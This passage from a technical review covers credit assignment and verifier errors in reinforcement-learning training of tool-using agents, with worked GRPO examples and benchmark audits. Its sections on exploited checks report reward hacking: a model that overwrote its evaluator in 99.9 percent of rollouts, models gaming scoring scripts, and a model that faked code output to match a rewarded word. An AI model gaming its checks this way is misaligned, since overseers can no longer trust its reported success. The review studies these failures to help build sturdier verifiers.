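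Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed, each with one tool call followed by an answer, and two fail, each with three calls followed by an answer. The successes contain 12 turns and the failures eight, which gives advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. The successes and failures each contain six calls in total. If all calls are equally long, their total credit is about −2.4, so the update tends to make tool calls less likely even though three-quarters of the rollouts succeeded. The ordinary GRPO calculation would give a total of −6.9.

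*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proves that, in the variant it studies, the total is negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than successful ones. Retries make this more likely, because models tend to call the tool again after an error. Many trainers also average over tokens instead of rollouts, which gives long failures extra weight.

In a run of 500 training steps with Qwen2.5-3B, tool calls had negative total credit in 404 batches. In 368 of those, the total was negative only because of the token weighting and would have been positive if every rollout had counted equally. Accuracy peaked at 39 percent at step 200 and fell to 27 percent by step 500, below the 35 percent of a reference model without tools. The share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69 percent in the first 200 steps to 48 percent in the remaining 300.

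A negative total doesn't prove that training is pushing the model in the wrong direction. When a model is already stuck, it may fail whether it makes another call or answers immediately. Training would then lower the probability of both choices, and the two effects would cancel out on average. But each rollout contains only one of the choices, so this cancellation also takes many rollouts.

Stronger evidence comes from the proposed correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, which has three parts:

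- If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, the trainer adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example above it would add 0.20, so the calls would receive +1.02 and −1.02.
- The trainer compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered directly, and adjusts the tokens that begin a tool call or an answer.
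- The model also learns to imitate tool calls saved from earlier correct rollouts.

The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks above that of the GRPO variant by 4.61 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights (33.24 against 28.63 percent) and by 3.61 points for one with 3 billion. Removing any one of its three parts lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points. The researchers leave variation between training seeds to future work, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

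Running code twice does little harm in a mathematics problem, but a refund agent that repeats a call may pay the customer twice. Raising the credit of all tool calls could therefore lead the agent to keep making some calls that it should stop making. However, the correction also helped on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smaller model's success rate was 67.2 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the GRPO variant.

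### Rating each step with a model

A trainer can have a model rate each step instead of giving all the steps one shared score. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model for agents that operate Android phones. People labelled whether each of 52,000 actions contributed to the task. Half the actions came from rollouts in AndroidWorld and half from a larger collection of apps. GPT-4o wrote reasons for the labels, and a copy of the agent's own model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, learned to produce both.

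PPO then used the ratings as rewards for every step. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the agent succeeded on 32.8 percent (38 tasks) before training, 37.0 percent (43) after PPO with a reward for the outcome, and 40.5 percent (47) after PPO with step ratings. The step ratings therefore gained four tasks over the outcome reward, a small margin for a single comparison. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* estimates that a single-run improvement of the size usually published in this field would have the wrong sign about a third of the time, if results varied as much as in its own experiments.

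Accurate labels are expensive. Chen and colleagues found that people labelled 98 percent of a sample correctly, while GPT-4o with a basic prompt labelled 86 percent correctly. They then used models trained on each set of labels to choose among three candidate actions at each step, without training the agent further. The model trained on human labels raised the success rate to 36.2 percent. The one trained on GPT-4o's labels raised it to 33.6 percent, barely above the untrained agent's rate.

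The published reward formula has terms for each step's rating and for correct formatting, but none for finishing the task. An agent could therefore earn more reward by taking extra steps that look useful, like the software-repair agent that collected bonuses for harmless searches. A single step is also hard to judge because, as *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) points out, the value of a click depends on what the agent does next. Opening a menu, for example, is useful only if the agent then picks the right item.

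### Milestones from successful rollouts

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the steps that match milestones. When an agent completes a task, a language model summarises the rollout as a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If a later rollout finds a shorter route, the model revises the list. During training, a text-comparison model checks whether the description of each action is similar enough to the next milestone, so the agent has to reach the milestones in order.

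In a successful rollout, only the steps that reach a milestone earn a bonus, so a needless search earns none. In a failed rollout, every step earns a reward equal to the fraction of milestones reached, and the steps that reached them earn a little more. Both kinds of rollout also receive the usual outcome reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in AndroidWorld and in MobileMiniWob++, a set of smaller tasks not used in training.

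| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B model | AndroidWorld, 7B model | MobileMiniWob++, 3B model | MobileMiniWob++, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome only | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Step ratings | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Milestones | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Milestones did best in all four columns, while step ratings beat the outcome reward in only two. Fixed milestones written by people came close, with 28.4 and 41.4 percent on AndroidWorld. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, where the 7B model's success rate fell from 14.3 to 9.5 percent after training with the outcome reward but rose to 19.0 percent with milestones. Judging by the percentages, there were only 21 such tasks, and the model solved three before training, two after training with the outcome reward and four after training with milestones.

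The method needs at least one success before it can produce any milestones. Its text comparison also doesn't check the software's records, so it could accept "refund $400 on order 1042" as a match for the milestone "refund $40 on order 1042", a mistake that a database check would catch.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps without a rating model or extra rollouts. Rollouts of one task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results, so GiGPO collects every action the agent took from that state and compares what followed.

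Each action's return is the reward that comes after it, discounted by a factor γ for every step in between. The action's step advantage is its return minus the average return from the same state. This difference can also be divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The trainer adds a multiple of the step advantage to the ordinary advantage for the whole rollout.

In an example from WebShop, one agent opens the second item on a results page, which is the wrong one, then goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another clicks "Next page" from the same results and fails. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the successful agent opens the first item two steps before the reward and the second item four steps before it. The returns are 0.90 for opening the first item, 0.81 for opening the second and 0 for clicking "Next page". Subtracting their average of 0.57 gives +0.33,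 +0.24 and −0.57. This ranks the actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent later recovered.

Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO improves on GRPO by more than 12 percent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and by more than 9 percent in WebShop, with almost no extra computing time. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* lists GiGPO at 65.0 percent on WebShop, between the GRPO variant and its own method.

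The comparison depends on what counts as the same state. *STAPO* (2026) requires structured observations to match exactly but accepts free-text observations that are similar. In office software, even identical screens can represent different states. The page for ticket 77 may look the same before and after the refund, but "Solve" is the right button only after the refund. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a state includes the environment, everything the agent has read and the number of steps left. Few pairs of long rollouts would match on all three.

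When few attempts reach matching states, each comparison of the actions taken there relies on only a few returns, and those returns also depend on everything the agent did afterwards. *AdaStep* (2026) therefore gives step advantages less weight at states where the choice of action explains little of the variation in returns.

### Matching a reference sequence

A developer who has a correct rollout can also compare the agent's calls with it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, generated 85 software environments with 842 tools and had a model attempt each task several times. They kept the best attempt as the reference, removed redundant calls and marked the arguments whose values didn't matter, such as a limit on the number of search results. The reward is

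*R* = α *R*(calls) + (1 − α) *R*(state) − γ *P*(length).

*R*(calls) measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, *R*(state) compares the final databases, and *P*(length) penalises long sequences. Here γ is the weight of that penalty, not a discount factor.

The two main terms compensate for each other's errors. An overly literal match would penalise an agent for making the same lookups in a different order, while the state comparison would not. But when a customer only asks a question, the database should not change, so the state comparison alone would pass an agent that did nothing.

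Xu and colleagues tested five values of α on BFCL. Weighting the two terms equally did best, with a peak accuracy of 41.38 percent, and using either term alone did worse. Reinforcement learning without prior training on demonstrations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.25 to 44.35 percent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but lowered it from 32.33 to 29.08 percent on τ²-bench, where the agent also has to talk to a simulated customer.

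Matching changes what the score counts, but several calls still share one score. To reduce how many calls share a score, the researchers treat each turn of the conversation as a separate training example, which has 3.3 steps on average.

### Restoring a snapshot and trying again

If the software can return to an earlier state, the developer can measure that state's value more directly. The value is the current agent's chance of success from that state. To estimate it, the developer restores a snapshot, lets the agent continue several times, and calculates the share of continuations that pass.

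Suppose two of eight continuations pass from the state just before an action, and six of eight pass from the state just after it. The estimated values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the action receives a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The standard error of this difference is 0.22, which is small enough to identify a decisive action. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 with similar confidence would take about 150 continuations from each state.

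The computation required rises quickly with the length of the task. Measuring one action this way takes 16 continuations. Measuring every action in a 20-action rollout takes 160, eight from the state before each action. Continuations from later states are shorter, so the 160 together contain as many steps as 84 full rollouts. The end state needs no continuations because the verifier has already scored it.

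*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by branching only where the agent is least certain of its next action. The method runs one rollout, picks *M* such points, and compares *K* actions at each, including the original. This takes 1 + *M*(*K* − 1) rollouts, or seven for two points with four actions each. An action's advantage is its result minus the average result of the other actions from the same point. If the original passes and so does one of the three alternatives, the original's advantage is 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67.

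Comparing rollouts that start from the same state removes the variance caused by earlier steps. Suppose half of all rollouts reach the middle of a task with a 90 percent chance of success and the other half with a 10 percent chance. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 across all rollouts but 0.09 among rollouts that start from either one of those midpoints, a reduction of 64 percent.

He and colleagues prove that this comparison is correct on average for the action at the branch point. They also pass a discounted share of that action's advantage back to earlier actions, and claim that the whole update is unbiased. That doesn't follow, because continuations from one state have an average advantage of zero whether the state is good or bad, so comparing them can't show whether the earlier actions were wise. Even so, the method beat the alternatives by 3.6 to 6.1 points on WebShop, ALFWorld and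 a software-repair benchmark, with the same number of scored rollouts.

The method assumes that a restored copy behaves exactly like the original. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software-repair agents, forbids background processes so that everything worth saving is on disk at the end of a turn. Where an environment can't save its state, *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) resets it and replays the recorded actions, which works only if the software responds identically each time. The refund task requires restoring three systems together. If the spreadsheet were restored to an earlier moment but the payment system kept a refund issued later, every continuation would start from a state that no real rollout could reach.

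### Crediting actions that only read

Looking up order 1042 changes no record, so a state check cannot detect it. This is probably why concentrated credit did worse than uniform credit in the earlier retail experiment. Each method needs other evidence that the lookup helped.

| Method | Why the lookup earns credit | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Same advantage for every step | The rollout passed | There are enough rollouts to separate useful lookups from useless ones |
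| Step ratings | A model considers the lookup useful | The model can tell what information the agent will need |
| Milestones | It matches a step on the list | A successful rollout included it, and the summary kept it |
| Same-state comparison | Other actions from that state led to worse results | Several rollouts reached the state and chose differently |
| Reference sequence | The reference contains the same call | The reference includes the useful lookups and no others |
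| Snapshots | More continuations pass after it than before | The restored state includes what the agent has read |

The harness must restore the agent's context as well as the software. Otherwise, the states before and after the lookup would be identical, and the lookup would receive no credit. *SPROUT* therefore saves the agent's context together with the disk. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, leaves the context alone when it rolls the software back, so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. That helps an agent search for a solution, but it would distort an estimate of the earlier state's value.

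With the context restored, the pass rate can show whether a lookup was useful or redundant. If the agent had already read the order details in the ticket, looking them up again would barely change its chance of passing. But the pass rate also depends on the agent's current ability. If the agent always types the wrong amount, $400, after finding the order, every continuation fails whether it starts before or after the lookup, so this necessary step gets no credit until the agent sometimes gets the amount right.

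## What does a wrong score do to training?

Most credit-assignment methods distribute a rollout's score among its steps, so an error in the score also affects the credit those steps receive. The false-pass rate, *a*, is the share of failed rollouts that the verifier scores as successes, and the false-fail rate, *b*, is the share of successful rollouts that it scores as failures.

### How often verifiers are wrong

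To measure either rate, someone has to establish what really happened. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, compared the built-in checks of five web benchmarks with human verdicts on the same rollouts. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) gives the results for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Passes that were real successes | Successes wrongly failed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100% | 8% |
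| VisualWebArena | 85% | 42% |
| WorkArena++ | 83% | 62% |
| WebArena | 79% | 46% |
| AssistantBench | 25% | 88% |
| All five | 84% | 44% |

WorkArena's checks, which read records in ServiceNow, were the most accurate. Abrich's edited runs showed earlier that these checks can miss unwanted changes, so their perfect score in the first column probably means that agents in this sample rarely made such changes.

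Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a lower rate on 165 WebArena tasks. They reviewed the GPT-5.5 runs marked as failures in four settings and concluded that the checks had rejected 47 of 239 successes, or 20 percent. They didn't review the passes, so the true value of *b* is higher if any of the passes counted in the 239 were false.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The score was wrong for 17.5 percent of the OSWorld rollouts and 21.7 percent of the WebArena rollouts, counting tasks that nobody could have completed, but for none of the 24 from WorkArena. These figures are shares of the fails, which can differ a lot from *b*. For example, in the best setting tested by Gan and colleagues, 12 fails were wrong, which is 10.5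 percent of the 114 fails but 19 percent of the 63 successes.

Some false fails come from an error in the expected answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-bench in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the verifier's expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations. An agent trained on this task could earn the reward only by giving the customer the wrong total.

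Other false fails come from requirements that the task never stated. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about a third of this command-line benchmark, needed repair. In 57 percent of those tasks, the instructions and the verifier didn't match. One verifier required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention.

### The agent that did nothing

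False passes have received less attention. In the best-known case, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never reads the request therefore earns the same full reward as one that looks up the fare rules and refuses, whereas inaction earned only a fraction of the reward under partial scoring.

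The problem persists. *Veritas* (2026) identified tasks in τ²-bench for which the verifier gives the same verdict whether the agent completes the task correctly or does nothing. It also tested Terminal-Bench with 133 altered versions of the reference solutions, and the official tests accepted 44. Of these, 15 had the same effect as the original, which leaves at most 29 false passes. These figures don't estimate *a*, because ordinary failures are seldom this close to success.

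Several teams have repaired WebArena. *WebChoreArena* (2025) estimates that errors in the original would have capped measured performance at around 80 percent, and *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks for its own tests. *WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks, checks the underlying records when a task changes something, and replaces text searches with comparisons suited to the type of value. On one agent, this reduced false fails by about 11 percent. According to ServiceNow's documentation, the agent must also state what kind of operation it performed and give a specific reason for any failure, such as missing permission. An empty response would then no longer pass an impossible task.

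Some benchmarks need less work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major faults and five minor ones in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

### Random errors shrink the gradient

Let *r* be the true result of a rollout, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let *v* be the verifier's verdict. A successful rollout passes with probability 1 − *b* and a failed one with probability *a*, so the expected verdict is

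E[*v* | *r*] = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *r*.

Suppose that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout succeeded, and not on how. The score-function estimator multiplies each verdict by ∇log *p* and averages the products:

E[*v* ∇log *p*] = *a* E[∇log *p*] + (1 − *a* − *b*) E[*r* ∇log *p*] = (1 − *a* − *b*) ∇*J*.

The first term disappears because the average of ∇log *p* is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. With *a* = 5 percent and *b* = 20 percent, the factor is 0.75, so the expected gradient is a quarter shorter but points in the same direction. If *a* and *b* sum to 1, the verdict is unrelated to the result and the agent learns nothing. If they sum to more than 1, training makes the agent worse.

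*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same three cases and tests them on Python programming. It predicts that random errors change the rate of learning but not its outcome, as long as the factor is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the experiments agreed with the theory on direction, but that false passes did more damage than the factor alone implies. At a factor of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 under a clean verifier.

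GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, which changes how much wrong verdicts shrink the update. When the true success rate is 2 percent, the false passes raise that standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.25. In large groups, the update therefore shrinks to 43 percent of its size with correct verdicts, compared with 75 percent without the division.

### Why rare successes are fragile

The average direction is of little help if most of the rewarded rollouts in each batch are failures. Suppose that an agent truly succeeds at a task 2 percent of the time, about the lowest rate that developers told Barber and Denain they would accept. In 10,000 rollouts, it succeeds 200 times and fails 9,800 times. With the same error rates as before, 160 successes and 490 failures pass, so about three quarters of the rewarded rollouts are failures.

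The table's last column shows how many more rollouts a trainer needs than it would with a perfect verifier to measure equally well whether one behaviour succeeds slightly more often than another.

| True success rate | Passes that are false | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 5.5 times as many |
| 10% | 36% | 2.2 times as many |
| 50% | 6% | 1.7 times as many |

The problem is hard to notice in GRPO because false passes make more groups look useful. With a perfect verifier, 15 percent of groups of eight would contain a success and provide a signal. With the faulty one, 42 percent contain a pass, but in 71 percent of those groups every pass is false. A lone pass gets an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it is real. Some algorithms give rare successes even more weight. Budianu and Bejar point out in a student project, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, that one of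 these algorithms gives a single mislabelled success on a hard problem the largest possible weight.

Training can still work because random false passes are spread across many kinds of failure, while the real successes have something in common. Over enough groups, the updates towards different failures cancel out. Filtered fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of passes doesn't benefit from this cancelling, since three quarters of the examples it imitates would be failures.

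### Errors that the agent can trigger

Errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to what the agent did, and a scoring program's errors usually depend on it. The text search for "$40" in the earlier example also matches "$400.00", so it passes every rollout that refunds $400, and training makes that mistake more likely.

Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's rollouts are correct, 5 percent make one particular mistake that the verifier always passes, and 93 percent fail in ways that it always catches. The false-pass rate is 5 out of 98, or 5.1 percent, almost the same as in the random example. Now give each of the three kinds of rollout its own logit and follow the exact policy gradient:

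| Stage of training | Verifier's pass rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7% | 2.0% |
| Early | 25% | 5.0% |
| Middle | 58% | 7.3% |
| Late | 99% | 1.9% |

At first, both passing behaviours grow at the expense of the failures that the verifier catches. But the mistake is more common than the correct behaviour, so the trainer reinforces it more often, and it eventually replaces the correct behaviour. If the same 5.1 percent of errors had been spread randomly across all failures, the true success rate would have approached 100 percent. The false-pass rate also rises during training, from 5 percent before the first update to about 99 percent at the late stage.

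Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced these effects deliberately in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task for which they had a perfect verifier, and then introduced faults into the verifier. Random errors slowed learning but left the final result about the same. A verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the right one gave nearly every rollout a reward by about step 50. The models stopped improving because there were almost no differences in reward left to learn from.

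In another variant, the verifier passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to begin with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

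Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to the outputs containing the trigger. A negative average means that the trigger tends to appear in wrong answers. A trigger that is common at the start and has a negative average leads to collapse, and one with a positive average leads to a plateau. A rare trigger with a negative average tends to die out before the model can exploit it.

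The overall error rate doesn't predict which of these will happen. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers, so that only errors on one side of the correct value passed, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse. One-sided errors steadily push the model towards answers that are too high or too low.

Systematic false fails are milder. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An agent would similarly learn a harmless habit from a refund verifier that accepted "40.00" in the log but rejected "40". The exception is a verifier that rejects every correct rollout of a task, because then the agent has no passing behaviour to find.

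### A bicycle without the bird

A plausible score can reward output that fails the task. In the Pelican environment of OpenEnv, the common interface for training environments, a model writes SVG, a text format for pictures, and checks written in code score the structure of the result. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that the checks rewarded shapes resembling a bicycle even though the model hadn't learned to draw the pelican. The developers then added a judge that looked at the picture, but its feedback gave the drawing model too little useful signal to solve the problem.

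A related project on watercolour painting at first scored an attempt zero whenever the drawing program timed out or the scorer was unavailable. The developer later excluded those attempts from the group.

### A controlled test with real programming checks

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how false passes from an existing set of software tests affect training. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises with about three tests each, and another project had written about 105 further tests per exercise. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model using GRPO with and without the further tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps each, so only the tests that determined the reward differed.

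The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on exercises that neither version had trained on, the model trained with the strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang ruled out with 95 percent confidence a difference of more than 0.75 points. The results were similar for two models from other families.

Systematic false passes did almost no measurable harm here, unlike in the arithmetic experiments, where a single word earned the reward on every problem. This is probably because the model had no general trick to learn. The wrong programs that passed were different for each exercise, the untrained model already wrote them, and their share of the passes didn't grow during training. But 400 steps with a small model on short exercises can't show what a stronger agent would discover in a longer run.

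Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and measured how often the weak tests passed a solution that the strong tests failed. This rate predicted well which exercises would later produce false passes in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The number of false passes was harder to establish. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewards in the main run that went to programs the strong tests failed, and found that only 48 percent had gone to programs that were definitely wrong. Many of the other programs had failed because of faults in the strong tests.

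### Exploited checks in agent training

Agents that use software can exploit more than accidental gaps in the checks, because they may have access to the verifier's files or the answer. The developers Barber and Denain interviewed named this exploitation, usually called reward hacking, as their main concern about quality. One gave the example of a model that looks up the solution instead of working it out, and another said that a grader needs many rounds of revision to become robust.

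Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of how often models exploit their scoring. In one set of tool-use tasks scored by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the scoring in 0 to 22.3 percent of cases. Better protection reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the success rate. In a separate training experiment, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One model ended up exploiting this in 99.9 percent of its rollouts, and it solved 1.2 percent of the programming problems. Such behaviour was most likely to take hold when rewards for honest solutions were scarce, as they are for an agent that rarely succeeds.

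### How much noise is tolerable?

Researchers disagree about how accurate a verifier has to be. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Python exercises and reversed some of the test results at random. When they reversed all the results in 20 percent of the groups, the validation score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0 percent reached without reversals. The 95 percent confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

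Reversing every score in a group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage, so with a probability *p* of reversal the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. A group that had no signal still has none. When the scores of 10 percent of individual rollouts were reversed instead, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4. These reversals can give two equally bad rollouts different scores, as in the task with a 2 percent success rate. Real verifiers seldom reverse a whole group, so the second result is closer to practice, though it rests on only two runs.

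*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that a model can learn almost as much from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier study and found that at least 16 percent were correct. When they removed these and trained a model on the rest, it scored 9 percent lower on a standard mathematics test than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded for putting its answer in the right format.

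The second experiment is closer to office software. It used 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions to be answered with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original tasks were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An error of this kind produces the same wrong score every time the task comes up, as in the $1,628 example, so averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove it.

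The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi point out that the results showing tolerance come from randomly reversed rewards, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong answers tied to particular questions. Random errors can do harm too. In another experiment that they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, close to the 75.9 percent it reached without reversals, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

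*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning. Its experiments trained two small models on school mathematics with random errors in the scores, and used more rollouts per problem to compensate, but the gap in accuracy persisted. One possible reason is that the prediction assumes unlimited training without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Gupta and Joshi explain that with such a penalty, training settles at a level that depends on the error rates, and more steps don't close the gap.

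Improvement after training is not enough to show that the verifier works. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen much of the test.

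Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents. The computer-use runs described earlier did train agents on imperfect judges, but none varied the judge's errors in a controlled way.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can correct the rewards with the formula that Sumyk and Kosovan used, (*v* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). In GRPO this correction has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undoes it. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which estimates the chance that a reward has been reversed, therefore makes its correction after these steps.

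*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for verifier errors. One needs both error rates, and the other needs only the false-fail rate. To estimate that rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10 percent of them is enough. When the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

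Egashira and colleagues say this correction effectively changes the learning rate. That fits the derivation above, where random errors mainly shorten the gradient. A correction based on average rates can't remove a systematic error, because it treats a mistake that always passes like any other pass. When Zhu and Kang tried the second correction on wrong answers tied to particular questions, it did no better than ordinary GRPO.

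### Looking for errors during training

A second verifier that never contributes to the reward can reveal exploitation. If the training score rises while the second score stays level or falls, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the first verifier rather than do the task. In the refund task, the training verifier might read the ticket page while the second compares snapshots of all three systems. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording this second score throughout training and measuring error rates on the agent's own rollouts at the start and end.

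The developer could also use the better verifier for some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct work. An expensive judge used every second step would still have to score half the rollouts.

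People can settle the cases on which the verifiers disagree. Dong and colleagues had two language models review all 150 rollouts, then asked two groups of people to check the 74 on which the models differed and 30 on which they agreed. Checking cases of agreement matters because both models can make the same mistake. Gan and colleagues had their reviewers rely first on records in the software, then on screenshots, and never let the agent's own account overrule either.

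Both audits covered only rollouts scored as failures, so neither could find a false pass. When successes are rare, it is better to start with the passes. In the example with a 2 percent success rate, a reviewer who opens 20 passing rollouts can expect 15 of them to be actual failures. A reviewer who opens failing rollouts at random would need about 230 to find one actual success. It would be better to begin with the failing rollouts that a second verifier had passed.

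## Can the missing gradient be restored, or the score supplemented?

In the methods described so far, the software's end state affects the model's weights almost entirely through the score. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence on the score in two ways. Some replace the steps that cannot be differentiated with smooth ones, so that a gradient can pass through. Others train the model on information that the score leaves out, such as error messages or the contents of a page.

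### Smoothing the random draw

The Gumbel-softmax method makes the choice of a token differentiable. It adds a random number to the network's output for each token, and the token with the highest total wins. If the random numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, each token's chance of winning equals the probability the network gives it. The method then replaces the single winner with a blend of tokens in which the winner has the largest share. Suppose the total for "40" is 0.5 higher than the total for "400", and all other tokens are far behind. At a temperature of 1 the blend is 62 percent "40", and at a temperature of 0.1 it is 99 percent. For fixed random numbers, the blend changes smoothly with the network's weights. A straight-through estimator passes only the winning token forward but computes the gradient from the blend.

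Whatever reads the token must then be differentiable too. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model, a neural network that scores text. The reward model can read a blend, which gives an accurate gradient but an unreliable score, or a real token, which gives a reliable score but a gradient that belongs to a different input. The paper mixes the two with a weight that adapts to each token. In the refund task, neither method can produce a gradient, because the payment system rejects the blend and returns no gradient for a real token.

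*SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies the smoothing to the model's reasoning, which no other software has to read. The model reasons in blends of tokens and writes its answer in ordinary ones. Training still uses GRPO's probability ratios and clipping, so the task's result still affects the weights only through the score.

### Differentiating a learned substitute

Engineers could also train a neural network to imitate the software, then differentiate the network. Levy and Ermon did this for small control problems with discrete actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2018). They replaced the next state with the average of the states that the policy's possible actions would produce, an average that varies smoothly with the action probabilities. This improved sample efficiency by a factor of 1.7 to 25.

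The method assumes that the average of two states is also a state. That is true of a pole's angle, but a payment system can't be halfway between having refunded order 1042 and having refunded order 1043. Levy and Ermon's error bound also assumes that small differences between two runs shrink from step to step, but the difference made by a wrong digit in an order number doesn't shrink.

A network can instead learn to predict only the reward. Voelcker and colleagues train one to predict the future reward of each action, then use the slope of its predictions to update the policy. Their method worked on more than 30 simulated robot tasks with the same settings. It limits the size of each update because the predictions are accurate only near the actions that the current policy takes.

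Suppose such a network has learned from three rollouts in which refunds of $39 and $400 failed and a refund of $40 passed. Many smooth curves fit these results. If the network's curve is still rising at $40, its gradient pushes an agent that already refunds the right amount to refund more. The software provides no gradient that could correct this slope.

### Correcting the substitute with the score

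Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, show how to use an imperfect substitute without inheriting its bias. Let *b* be the sampled action, *R*(*b*) its reward and *c*(*b*) the reward that the substitute predicts. Their estimator, LAX, is

*ĝ* = [*R*(*b*) − *c*(*b*)] ∇log *p*(*b*; θ) + ∇*c*(*b*).

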